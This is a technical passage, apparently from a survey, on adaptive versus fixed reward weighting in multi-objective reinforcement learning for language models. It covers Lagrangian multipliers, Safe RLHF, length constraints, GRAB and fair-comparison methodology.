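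In the example, a proportional term with a coefficient of 1 makes the weight λ + (p − 0.5), where λ is still the running total. The swings now shrink by about 5% per step, and the model settles at p = 0.5. The weight falls as soon as brevity improves, before the running total does. This works only if the model changes gradually. If the trainer found the best p in every round, p would still jump between 0 and 1.

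Damping can even hold a model inside a dent. In the previous section's example, J₁ = x² and J₂ = (1 − x)², and a floor of 0.25 on J₂ requires x = 0.5. With a plain multiplier and small, equal steps for x and λ, the model moves away from this point without oscillating, because the point is a minimum of the weighted reward. Adding a proportional term with a coefficient above 4 makes the point stable. A damped multiplier can reach a final model that fixed weights cannot, although a mixture of the two end models would still have higher average rewards.

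On a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, Stooke and colleagues found that the extra terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In one driving task, both methods earned a reward of 2.91. The extra terms lowered the mean safety cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the 99th percentile rose from 64 to 83. Damping steadies the average cost over training but does not directly control the worst episodes.

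Another remedy is an optimistic update, which extrapolates from the latest change. In the example, the latest change in λ was the step size times the previous shortfall, so extrapolating λ is equivalent to adding a small proportional term. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies this idea to language models that must meet minimum scores on several objectives, and claims a guarantee for the last model as well as the average.

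### Removing the ties

A KL penalty makes the inner problem strictly concave, so each λ has a single best policy. If the reference model writes accurate and brief responses equally often, the solution in the example is

p/(1 − p) = exp((1 − λ)/β)

At λ = 1, the only solution is p = 0.5, so a fixed weight of 1 now works. But when β is small, a slightly wrong weight still moves the model almost to one end. An adjusted multiplier corrects such errors, so it is useful even when a suitable fixed weight exists.

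The penalty stops the swings only if the multiplier's steps are small enough. If the trainer finds the best policy in every round, the example converges when the step size η is below 8β. This limit is 0.8 for β = 0.1 and 0.16 for β = 0.02, so with the earlier step size of 0.3, the multiplier would settle in the first case but not in the second.

A fixed penalty can also work if it applies only to a shortfall. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of an adjusted multiplier. In the example, the developer could maximise

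p − ρ × max(0, 0.5 − J₂)

For any ρ above 1, this has a single maximum at p = 0.5, so the developer doesn't need to know that threshold exactly, only to choose a ρ that exceeds it. The coefficient ρ is fixed, but brevity's weight in the gradient switches between 0 when the model meets the floor and ρ when it doesn't. With finite steps, the model would therefore jitter around the floor.

### Keeping the multiplier after training

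Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the swings continue after training. They include the multipliers in the policy's observed state and train the policy to do well across many multiplier values. In use, the system keeps updating the multipliers from the rewards it collects, and the policy switches behaviour in response. They prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement, and that the reward is close to the best possible if the multipliers are updated in small steps.

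The augmented method also avoids a delay in the ordinary method. When a policy and its multiplier were trained together, the multiplier crossed the critical value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour. In a test where the agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time respectively, all 100 runs of the augmented method met the requirements.

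A language-model service could do the same by scoring its live responses and updating a multiplier that the model takes as input. The limit would then hold on average over many requests, but individual users could still get very different responses depending on when they asked.

Averaging all the policies from training also meets the limit, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this usually requires storing every policy's parameters. In the two-response example, an equal mixture of two saved models is enough to meet the limit.

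### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's preferences. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments.

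The cost model needs a meaningful zero. Training on preferences alone determines only the differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the data equally well, and any limit would be arbitrary. The annotators therefore also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to give safe responses negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs.

Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They updated the logarithm of the multiplier, where J_C is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit:

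ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × J_C

This keeps λ positive, but it rises slowly after a long safe period. With α at 0.04 and an excess cost of 1, one update raises λ by 4% when λ is 1, but by only 0.4% when λ is 0.1. The trainer also divides the combined loss by 1 + λ so that a larger penalty for harm doesn't make the whole update larger.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Both people and GPT-4 also judged the responses more helpful. But each round used new preference data and new reward and cost models, and the last two added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the multiplier is only one possible cause of the improvement.

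Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly in a separate experiment. They trained models on R − νC, where R is the reward and C is the cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. In GPT-4's comparisons of these models with Alpaca-7B, high and low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted multiplier.

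This is a wider search than most papers give their baselines, but it has two weaknesses. The formula for the fixed runs doesn't divide by 1 + ν, so a high ν also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The search also omits the natural control, a run with ν fixed at the value that λ reached by the end of the adaptive run.

### Limits on the rewards themselves

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used limits to prevent over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what people want, and beyond some score, which the researchers call the proxy point, responses get worse as the reward rises. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They used a set of other text-quality measures as the true standard.

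To find the proxy points, they trained on each reward alone and noted where the true standard peaked before falling. Because the two rewards are correlated, they also fitted a surface to the results to estimate the best pair of scores, which differed from the two separate peaks. Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while bringing both rewards to these scores. The method's multipliers can be negative, so it also lowers a reward that goes too high.

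The fixed-weight baseline used the best weights from 10 runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. Over five seeds, the method with exact targets did best, slightly ahead of one that treated the proxy points as minimum scores. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. The constrained method also held up better than fixed weights when training ran three times as long.

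The comparison is fair in the number of runs, but the two methods have different goals. Fixed positive weights still reward increases past the proxy point, while the constrained method trains the model to stop there. Part of the gain could come from stopping rather than from adjusting the weights. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested fixed weights on the squared distance from each target, which did worse. But that formula penalises variation between responses as well as a wrong average, so it isn't an exact control.

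They kept each multiplier between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1 for minimum scores, because noise made the updates unstable. One of their constrained methods still did poorly, which they attribute to instability. They acknowledge that the theory guarantees convergence only for the averages over training.

The fixed-weight baseline also adjusts one weight, the KL coefficient, which rises when the model drifts beyond a threshold and falls otherwise. Many training recipes described as static may therefore already adjust one weight to enforce a limit.

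### What should a safety limit measure?

A model can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give many unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe only if its cost is zero or less. If half of a model's responses have a cost of −4 and half have a cost of 2, the average is −1, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though half the responses are unsafe. A developer can avoid this by scoring each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, which makes the average equal to the rate of unsafe responses.

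Sampling error is another problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. If a model gives 5 unsafe responses to 500 test prompts, its measured rate is 1%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 2.1%. A developer who needs 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% should reject this model or test it further.

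*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other departures from *Safe RLHF*: RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of their average, and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

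### Limits on response length

Length suits this method because a program can measure it exactly. *Leash* (2025) maximises the task reward subject to a limit on expected length. It reports that the model meets the limit early in training and that the multiplier then gradually stabilises.

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimises the length budget subject to a minimum level of performance. While the model meets that minimum, the multiplier stays small and the budget shrinks. The developer must then choose the required accuracy, which may be easier than guessing how many tokens a problem needs.

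*When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a length multiplier against fixed weights. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, with rewards for format, task performance and length. The fixed weights on format and task were 1 and 2. The length multiplier started at 1 and changed after each step by 0.01 times the relative excess over a target length. The table below shows how often the model located an event in a video with at least 50% overlap, averaged over three seeds.

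| Weight on length | Events located | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| Fixed at 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| Fixed at 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| Adjusted multiplier | 40.2% | 556 |
| GRAB | 43.4% | 579 |

Compared with a fixed weight of 1, the adjusted multiplier cut length by 40% and accuracy by 2.7 points. To compare it with fixed weights at the same length, we can mix two of the fixed-weight models. Sending 19% of requests to the model with a weight of 1 and the rest to the model with a weight of 4 would also average 556 tokens, with an accuracy of 38.8%. The multiplier's accuracy is 1.4 points higher than this mixture's, although a fixed weight of 2 or 3 might match it.

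Changes in the multiplier may not explain the shorter responses. Training responses averaged roughly 2,500 to 3,100 tokens and the target was 2,500, so the multiplier could rise by only about 0.0024 per step. Reaching 2 would take more than 400 steps. In a much shorter run, the multiplier would have stayed close to 1, and the result should have resembled the run with a fixed weight of 1.

Li and colleagues propose GRAB, a method that computes new weights for every group of responses. It was more accurate than the multiplier on all nine measures across four benchmarks, with responses of about the same length. They argue that this is because a single global multiplier applies the same trade-off between accuracy and length to every prompt, when some prompts allow more shortening than others.

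In theory, however, the best way to enforce a limit on average length is to use a single length weight for all prompts. If one more token helps accuracy more on prompt A than on prompt B, moving a token from B to A raises average accuracy without changing average length. At the optimum, no such move helps, so an extra token adds the same accuracy on every prompt whose response can still be lengthened or shortened. A single weight already allows some responses to shrink more than others, so GRAB's advantage more likely comes from how training proceeds than from a better definition of the trade-off.

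GRPO can also weaken the multiplier's control. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so λ cancels when the responses to a prompt differ only in their length rewards. The pressure on length from such prompts disappears only when λ is exactly zero or the length reward stops varying. Li and colleagues reduce the problem with a length reward that is constant below 1,596 tokens.

Even an exact limit applies only to the prompts and sampling settings used in training. Li and colleagues had to tune the training target to 2,500 tokens to get the output lengths they wanted, and the resulting model averaged 556 tokens on one benchmark and 4,489 on another. A developer who needs a particular length in deployment must therefore train on similar prompts or search for the right target, which brings back some of the tuning the multiplier was meant to avoid.

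## Do adaptive weights beat well-tuned fixed weights?

Most of the experiments described so far compare an adaptive rule with one fixed setting, or a few. If the rule wins, it may be doing something fixed weights can't, or the fixed weights may have been poorly chosen. A better test trains models with many different fixed weights, plots the front they reach, and checks whether the adaptive run lands beyond it. Researchers in multi-task learning studied this question in 2022, and most of their results were unfavorable to the adaptive methods.

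### An earlier debate in multi-task learning

In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks, such as translating English into French and into Chinese, from labelled examples. Each task has a loss, which measures the network's errors, and ordinary training minimises a weighted sum of the losses. By 2022 researchers had proposed many methods that adjust the weights or gradients during training, including minimum-norm weighting and PCGrad. PCGrad removes from each task's gradient the part that points against another task's gradient.

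Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared these methods with the simplest baseline, a sum in which every task has a weight of 1. They didn't tune the weights, but did tune the regularisation, the standard techniques for keeping a network from fitting its training examples too closely. No adaptive method clearly beat the plain sum on any of three image datasets. On CelebA, where the network predicts 40 attributes of a face, PCGrad took about 35 times as long to train as the plain sum.

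Their fourth test used reinforcement learning in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm learns 10 or 50 tasks. Earlier papers had reported that PCGrad beat equal weights on these tasks. Kurin and colleagues let the algorithm store more past experience, penalised large parameters in the policy and changed how it normalised rewards. Equal weights then did about as well as every adaptive method that ran successfully. With 50 tasks, equal weights took about 15 hours per run, while PCGrad and minimum-norm weighting each took more than a week.

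Kurin and colleagues suggest that adaptive methods looked good partly because they restrict training. Minimum-norm weighting, for example, stops wherever two gradients point in opposite directions, even if the total loss could still fall. This helps a network that would otherwise memorise its training examples, but on CelebA, simply summing the losses did equally well if training stopped early enough. The benefit may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes new responses at every step instead of learning to reproduce fixed labels.

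Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested a range of fixed weights on small models trained to translate English into French and one other language. They varied the share of French examples instead of the weights themselves, because drawing a task's examples more often has the same average effect as raising its weight. They tried nine values from 10% to 90%, each with six learning rates, and so trained 54 models for each trade-off front. They also tuned the learning rates of the adaptive methods and trained every model for the same number of steps.

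With Chinese or German as the second language, the adaptive methods landed at different points on the same front as the fixed weights. In most runs the adaptive weights hardly changed, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. With Romanian, which had only 0.6 million training examples compared with 41 million for French, fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The adaptive methods kept their weights nearly equal and did clearly worse.

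A larger network could have been a better use of the extra computation. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. A network with four times as many layers, trained with fixed weights, ran at about the same reduced speed and reached a better front throughout.

Xin and colleagues also looked for the source of the gains reported in earlier papers. Researchers often tune a learning rate by trying three values, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches with different starting values, and the best result varied six to seven times as much between searches as between random seeds. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore misses most of the uncertainty when tuning is this coarse. On CelebA, published error rates for minimum-norm weighting ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%, a far wider gap than the differences between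 methods that these papers were meant to measure.

The two 2022 papers reach different conclusions about Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which one task's loss is about ten times the other's. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best fixed-weight models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. This may be because Kurin and colleagues chose the best epoch separately for each measure of quality. Their results for a single run could therefore come from different saved models, which hides the trade-off a single deployed model would face.

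Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) support the case for tuning in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*. They swept the weights for pairs of image tasks and pairs of image sources, using networks of several sizes. The best weights were rarely equal, even on a dataset where training with equal weights optimizes the same average that the test measures. Gradients conflicted throughout training, but the frequency of conflict depended little on the weights or network size. The final results depended on both, so frequent conflict does not reliably indicate that the weights are wrong.

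Royer and colleagues also found that different weights often ranked in the same order across network sizes within one family. A developer could then search for weights on a small network and reuse them on a large one. This may work less well with GRPO, where an objective's influence depends on how much its scores vary within a group. A small model that almost never answers correctly would learn mostly from format and length, whatever the nominal weights, so its best weights might not suit a model that answers correctly half the time.

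Xin and colleagues did not settle the question for reinforcement learning, where there is reason to expect adaptation to matter more. In supervised learning, the network is trained on the right answer for every example, whereas in reinforcement learning a language model learns only from the responses it writes. If too much weight on brevity early in training stops it from writing long solutions, later updates can't reward the correct long ones. Results on Meta-World don't fully settle the question either, because its rewards belong to separate tasks, while in multi-objective alignment several rewards apply to the same response.

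### A network too small for its tasks

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that fixed weights can miss good solutions. They studied a linear network in which a shared layer computes q features and each of k tasks makes predictions from them. If q is at least k, every task can reach its best result at once, so the weights don't matter. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the features.

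Consider three tasks that share a single feature. We can represent the feature and each task's ideal prediction as arrows of length 1, and score a task by the square of the inner product between its arrow and the feature's. Suppose the inner product between any two tasks' arrows is −0.2. The best balanced feature then scores (0.36, 0.36, 0.36), and no other feature dominates it. Three more features each favour one task:

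(0.8, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.8)

For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced feature's weighted sum is 0.36. The weighted sums of the three specialised features average 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Fixed weights therefore never select the balanced feature.

This case is like response B in the earlier example, and random choice helps here too. Picking one of the three specialised networks at random for each input gives an average of 0.4 on every task. Hu and colleagues also propose randomisation as a remedy.

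They prove that, with one shared feature, the Pareto front lies on a single smooth surface only if some of the arrows can be reversed so that no two have a negative inner product. Otherwise the front consists of several surfaces, and weighted sums can miss points where these meet. With two tasks, reversing one arrow is always enough. The translation experiments by Xin and colleagues had two tasks each, so they might not have revealed this problem even if it also affects larger, non-linear networks.

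Hu and colleagues report that, on a real dataset, adaptive methods found balanced solutions that fixed weights did not. Their proof concerns networks with too few features, but a shortage of features is probably not the main reason three rewards conflict in a language model with billions of parameters. Accuracy and brevity can conflict in a model of any size, because some problems take many steps to solve.

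### How GRAB chooses its weights

The closest equivalent for language models is the video experiment by Li and colleagues, which the previous section used to assess a length multiplier. They compared their adaptive method, GRAB (group-relative advantage balancing), with a sweep of fixed weights. GRAB applies the minimum-norm idea to rewards instead of gradients, and computes new weights for every group of responses:

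1. Subtract the group's mean from each reward, and drop any reward that doesn't vary within the group.
2. Divide each remaining reward by its standard deviation.
3. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give the weighted sum of these standardised rewards the smallest variance.
4. Apply the weights to the rewards from step 1, before the division, then add them up and normalise the total as in GRPO.

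Step 3 minimises the sum of α_l α_m ρ_lm over all pairs of rewards, including each reward paired with itself, where ρ_lm is the correlation between rewards l and m. This gives less weight to each of the rewards that rise and fall together, and more to a reward that moves against the others. Suppose format and task performance have a correlation of 0.5. If length is uncorrelated with both, the weights for format, task performance and length are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. If length's correlation with each is −0.5, the weights become 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45, so a strong conflict changes them only slightly in this case.

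With two rewards, the weights don't adapt at all. Writing α for the first weight and ρ for the correlation, the variance is

α² + (1 − α)² + 2α(1 − α)ρ = 1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − ρ)

For any ρ below 1, this is smallest at α = 0.5, where α(1 − α) is largest. Li and colleagues point this out, and the weights they recorded in such groups were always 0.50. The factor of one half then cancels in step 4, so GRAB gives exactly the same advantages as GRPO with equal weights, and a developer with only an accuracy reward and a length reward would gain nothing from using it.

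Only GRAB's weights are independent of reward scale, although Li and colleagues describe the method itself that way. Multiplying a reward by 10 leaves its correlations unchanged, so α stays the same. Step 4 applies α to a reward with ten times the spread, which gives that reward much more influence on the update. MO-GRPO and GDPO avoid this problem by normalising each reward before adding them together.

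### GRAB against a sweep of fixed weights

The model in this experiment describes the events in the video and reasons about them before answering a question. The task reward measures either how well the model located an event in time or whether it chose the right option, depending on the question.

The next table adds equal weights and two more overlap thresholds to the previous section's results for locating events. Each percentage is the share of the model's answers that overlapped with the correct interval by at least the stated amount. All results are averages over three seeds.

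| Weights (format, task, length) | 30% overlap | 50% overlap | 70% overlap | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 62.4% | 42.1% | 23.8% | 1,180 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 63.2% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 931 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 59.8% | 40.6% | 21.8% | 846 |
| (1, 2, 4) | 57.5% | 37.8% | 19.6% | 468 |
| GRAB | 63.7% | 43.4% | 24.6% | 579 |

At 50% overlap, accuracy ranges from 37.8% to 42.9% depending on the fixed weights, and the longest responses are 2.5 times as long as the shortest. A paper that compares its method only with equal weights could therefore report a gain of more than two points that a different fixed setting would also achieve.

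GRAB still does better than this sweep. It dominates three of the four fixed settings, and the fourth produces shorter responses but is much less accurate. Sending 24% of requests to the (1, 2, 1) model and the rest to the (1, 2, 4) model matches GRAB's average of 579 tokens, but this mixture's accuracy at 50% overlap is 39.0%, 4.4 points below GRAB's.

The saving in length appears to be real, because the difference was 352 tokens and the standard deviation across seeds was only 14 tokens for the (1, 2, 1) setting and 9 for GRAB. The half-point gain in accuracy is less certain, at about twice its standard error. Across all four benchmarks, Li and colleagues report that GRAB used 13% to 39% fewer tokens than (1, 2, 1). The savings were largest on locating events, and were 13% and 15% on general questions about longer videos. GRAB was more accurate on seven of the nine measures and slightly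 less accurate on the other two.

This is better evidence for adaptive weights than a comparison with a single baseline, but the sweep has a large gap. The abstract calls the fixed weights "exhaustively hand-tuned", yet the sweep contains only four settings. No fixed-weight run used a length weight between 1 and 4 with the other two weights at 1 and 2, the range where responses of about 579 tokens would probably occur.

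The sweep also tests few weights on format. In groups where all three rewards varied, GRAB's weights averaged 0.15 for format, 0.39 for the task and 0.46 for length. Format therefore had 0.38 times the weight of the task, compared with 0.5 or 1 times in the fixed runs. GRAB's weights varied little from group to group, with standard deviations of 0.11, 0.06 and 0.07. Fixed weights of about (1, 2.6, 3.1) would match these average ratios, but Li and colleagues don't report a run with them.

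That missing run matters because GRAB differs so little from GRPO with equal weights (1, 1, 1). The two methods are identical in groups where only two rewards vary, so GRAB's whole advantage must come from groups where all three do. In those groups, GRAB raises the ratio of length to task only from 1 to about 1.2, but lowers the ratio of format to task from 1 to 0.38. Much of the gain could therefore come from giving format less weight, which a fixed setting can also do.

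Li and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, and GRAB beat equal-weight GRPO on all four benchmarks. On VideoMME, for example, accuracy was 67.0% with GRAB and 64.8% with equal-weight GRPO. They didn't repeat the sweep at this size, so the result doesn't show how GRAB compares with tuned weights there.

### One adaptive run or several fixed ones?

Even if some fixed setting could match GRAB, a developer would have to find it. Li and colleagues point out that each setting requires a separate run, while GRAB needs only one. This is a good practical argument, and it gets stronger as the number of rewards grows. If weights are multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 11 settings for two rewards, 66 for three, 286 for four, and 8,008 for the seven rewards in *CorrGRPO*'s programming experiment.

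A sensible search needs far fewer runs than a full grid. In the video experiment, responses got shorter each time the ratio of length weight to task weight rose. A developer with a target length could therefore try the middle of the range, rule out half of it based on whether the responses are too long or too short, and repeat. Three runs would narrow the range to an eighth of its original width. For larger searches, Royer and colleagues propose population-based training, which trains several models at once and replaces the worst settings with altered copies of the best. This usually changes settings in the middle of a run, so it can become a form of dynamic weighting.

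The comparison also depends on how long each adaptive run takes. In the Meta-World test with 50 tasks, a developer could finish at least 11 runs with equal weights in the time of one PCGrad run. Rules that use only the rewards, such as SAW and GRAB, add so little time that one adaptive run takes about as long as one fixed run. If the developer has to try several exponents, targets or update speeds for the adaptive rule, the comparison should include the time for those runs too.

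A single adaptive run takes the least compute if the developer will accept whatever trade-off it produces. Li and colleagues write that "nobody selected" GRAB's result. GRAB has no setting for priorities, so a developer who wanted 400-token responses would have to change the rewards themselves, for example by starting the length penalty earlier, and then search again with more runs. A sweep of fixed weights takes more compute at first but gives the developer a set of models to choose from.

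### Many trade-offs from a few runs

Developers can also get many trade-offs without training a model for each. In a technique called rewarded soups, they train a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, then average the copies' parameters. They can average the copies in any proportions, so with three rewards, three training runs give a continuous range of models.

A simple case explains why this can work. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and θᵢ for the parameters that are best for objective i. Suppose each objective falls with the squared distance from its own best point:

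Jᵢ = cᵢ − ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

For weights that add up to 1, the weighted sum is highest at θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Kθ_K. Averaging the copies with these weights therefore gives the same model as training with them. In a real network, the objectives differ in which parameters they are most sensitive to, so the average can fall short of the front.

Averaging models can also reach points inside a dent. In the earlier example of a front that is all dent, averaging the two end models gives x = 0.5, where fixed weights can't keep a model. But choosing between the same two models at random gives twice the averaged model's score on both objectives, so a developer should compare an averaged model with this kind of mixture before using the averaged one.

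Xiong and Singh also used parameter averaging as a baseline, but they didn't search for the best proportions, so their results don't show how good the best averaged model would have been.

A second approach trains one model that takes the weights as an input. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) draws random weights for each episode, gives them to the policy and trains it on the weighted reward. The training objective is the weighted return averaged over all these weights. If the network is flexible enough, the best solution for this average is also the best for each set of weights. If it isn't, training trades performance on some weights for performance on others, and the weights drawn most often count for more.

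In tests by Terekhov and Gulcehre, the method covered the front of Deep Sea Treasure, apart from a few poor results when the weight on fuel was close to zero. It can't be expected to cover every front. In the concave version of the game that Shah and Jeewa used, weighted sums found only the two ends, and giving the weights to the policy as an input doesn't change which points maximise the weighted sum.

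The model may also learn to ignore the weights and do something acceptable for all of them. To prevent this, Ambadkar and colleagues add a penalty in D³PO. They penalise the policy unless the KL divergence between its behaviour under two slightly different sets of weights is proportional to the difference between those weights. They report that a single network trained this way did better than collections of 200 networks given the same limited amount of experience.

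The penalty has a drawback when the best behaviour doesn't change smoothly with the weights. In the three-response example, A is the best choice for every first weight above 0.5, so a model that behaves differently at 0.7 and 0.8 gives up some reward for at least one of those weights. The penalty spreads the model's behaviour more evenly along the front, but the model is no longer optimised for exactly what the user asked for.

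Both experiments used simulated control tasks. To train a language model in this way with GRPO, a developer could write the weights into the prompt. All responses in a group would need the same weights, because GRPO computes each response's advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group. The developer could then plot a whole front from one model and check whether an adaptive run achieves a trade-off beyond it.

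### What a fair test needs

The fixed-weight baseline should be a sweep that includes the average weights from the adaptive run. The trainer can log the weights during that run, so finding their average takes no search. If a fixed run at the average weights does as well as the adaptive run, the adaptive rule is useful for finding good weights rather than for changing them during training.

If the adaptive run does better, a researcher can investigate why by replaying its logged weights, step by step, in a new run with a different seed. The weights still change over time but no longer respond to the model. If the replay performs as well as the original, a simple schedule would be enough. For GRAB, the equivalent control would shuffle the weights among groups with the same number of varying rewards, to test whether each group needs its own weights.

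A comparison of adaptive and fixed weights should keep everything else the same, including clipping, learning rate and the way the algorithm normalises rewards. Hu and colleagues report in *CorrGRPO* that their change to the normalisation moved the front outward without changing the developer's relative weights. If a rule changes both the weights and the normalisation, its whole gain could come from the normalisation.

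Both sides also need the same tuning budget, counted in total computation. This includes the search over learning rates, which mattered more than the choice of method in the multi-task experiments. Moskovitz and colleagues came close by giving each side ten tuning runs. The researcher should then retrain the chosen settings with new seeds. If four settings are equally good and each gets one run, the top scorer will look about one standard deviation better than it is.

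The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of size d with 80% probability takes about 16 × (s/d)² runs per method, where s is the standard deviation between runs. In the mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues, two adaptive rules differed by 2.5 points and the standard deviation was about 2 points. Detecting that difference would take about ten runs of each rule, but the experiment had two runs of one and three of the other. For the video model, where the standard deviation was 0.3, two or three runs per method are enough to detect a difference of one point.

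The test should compare models from the end of training, at a step the researcher chose in advance. If the researcher selects from saved checkpoints instead, they should use the same selection procedure for both methods and retest the selected models on new prompts. In Xin and colleagues' CelebA results, error rates were 0.3 to 0.5 points lower on the data used to choose the models than on separate test data. On the test data, equal weights and minimum-norm weighting differed by only 0.3 points.

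Finally, the researcher should report every objective separately, because a single average can favour whichever method emphasises the objectives it weights most. When Xin and colleagues gave French 90% of the weight in the final score, minimum-norm weighting beat PCGrad, but the order reversed when they weighted French and Chinese equally. A well-chosen fixed setting beat both methods for every weighting they tried.

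## What does changing the weights cost, and what can go wrong?

A fair comparison of fixed and adaptive weights includes the computation each requires, and adaptive rules differ greatly in how much they add. Some slow every training step considerably, while others take almost no time to run but introduce settings that may each need further training runs to tune. Adapting the weights also changes the training goal during the run, in response to scores that may be noisy or easy to exploit.

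### Computation

With fixed weights, the trainer adds up the rewards first, so one backward pass per batch gives the gradient. Minimum-norm weighting and the influence rule of Lu and colleagues need a separate gradient for every objective, which takes up to one extra backward pass for each. If writing and grading responses takes 60% of a step and the update takes 40%, repeating the update for each of three objectives makes the step 80% longer.

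Memory can be a tighter limit than time. At two bytes per number, one full gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB, and three take 42 GB. GAPO avoids this by using only the last layer's gradients, so its guarantee covers only that layer.

| Method | Extra work in each step | Size of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gradients | Up to one backward pass per objective | Xin and colleagues' translation runs slowed from about 12 to 5 steps per second |
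| Hypervolume multiplier | Writing and grading answers to a validation set | Grows with the validation set |
| SAW | Mean and standard deviation of each reward | Less than 3% of a step |
| GRAB | A small optimisation for each group | Less than 0.002% of a step |

Validation can require a lot of extra computation. If a training step uses 1,024 responses and the validation set has 500 prompts, the model has to generate about 50% more responses to update the multiplier. GRAB adds negligible time. With groups of 16, Li and colleagues found that computing the weights took 1 millisecond of a 211-second step. The calculation uses only the rewards, so it doesn't get slower as the model grows.

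In the one direct comparison, the tool-calling experiment in *SAW*, a gradient-based weighting method took more computation than SAW but was no more accurate. SAW's accuracy was higher in all four settings, by 0.09 to 0.75 points, and in one of them the gradient-based method did worse than equal weights. Differences this small may be chance, but they give a developer no reason to run the extra passes.

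### New settings to tune

SAW needs little more than the lowest possible score for each reward. Saturation-aware reweighting needs the lowest and highest possible scores, plus an exponent. With four rewards, a developer using fixed weights chooses four numbers. AdaReward adds 16: four targets, a floor and a ceiling for each weight, two step sizes, a smoothing factor and an update interval.

Qian and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning stage took about 22 hours on eight H200 GPUs. Testing every combination of two values for each of four settings (the two step sizes, the smoothing factor and the interval) would take 16 runs, or about 15 days on the same GPUs. A developer could instead use those runs to test 16 sets of fixed weights.

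With a short update interval and light smoothing, the weights follow the scores closely, including their noise. Lengthening the interval and smoothing more heavily suppress the noise but leave the weights out of date when the model learns quickly. Qian and colleagues update the weights every five steps so that the model has time to learn under one set before the next change.

### Parts of the trainer that lag behind

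When the weights change, other parts of the training system may still reflect the old ones. In PPO, one such part is the value network, whose reward predictions serve as the baseline. Suppose a model averages 0.9 on one objective and 0.3 on the other. With equal weights, the network learns to predict 0.6. If the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2, the true average becomes 0.78, so responses score an average of 0.18 above the baseline. If each update closes 10% of the remaining gap, the network needs 22 updates to close 90% of the original gap.

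When the weights change, the predictions of PPO's value network lag behind. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt only adds noise to the gradient. But PPO also uses the network's predictions for unfinished responses to decide which tokens get credit, so errors that vary along a response can credit the wrong tokens. A developer can avoid most of this lag by training the network to predict each objective separately and combining the predictions with the current weights. GRPO doesn't have this problem because it has no value network and calculates a new baseline from each group of responses, using the same weights as for the rewards.

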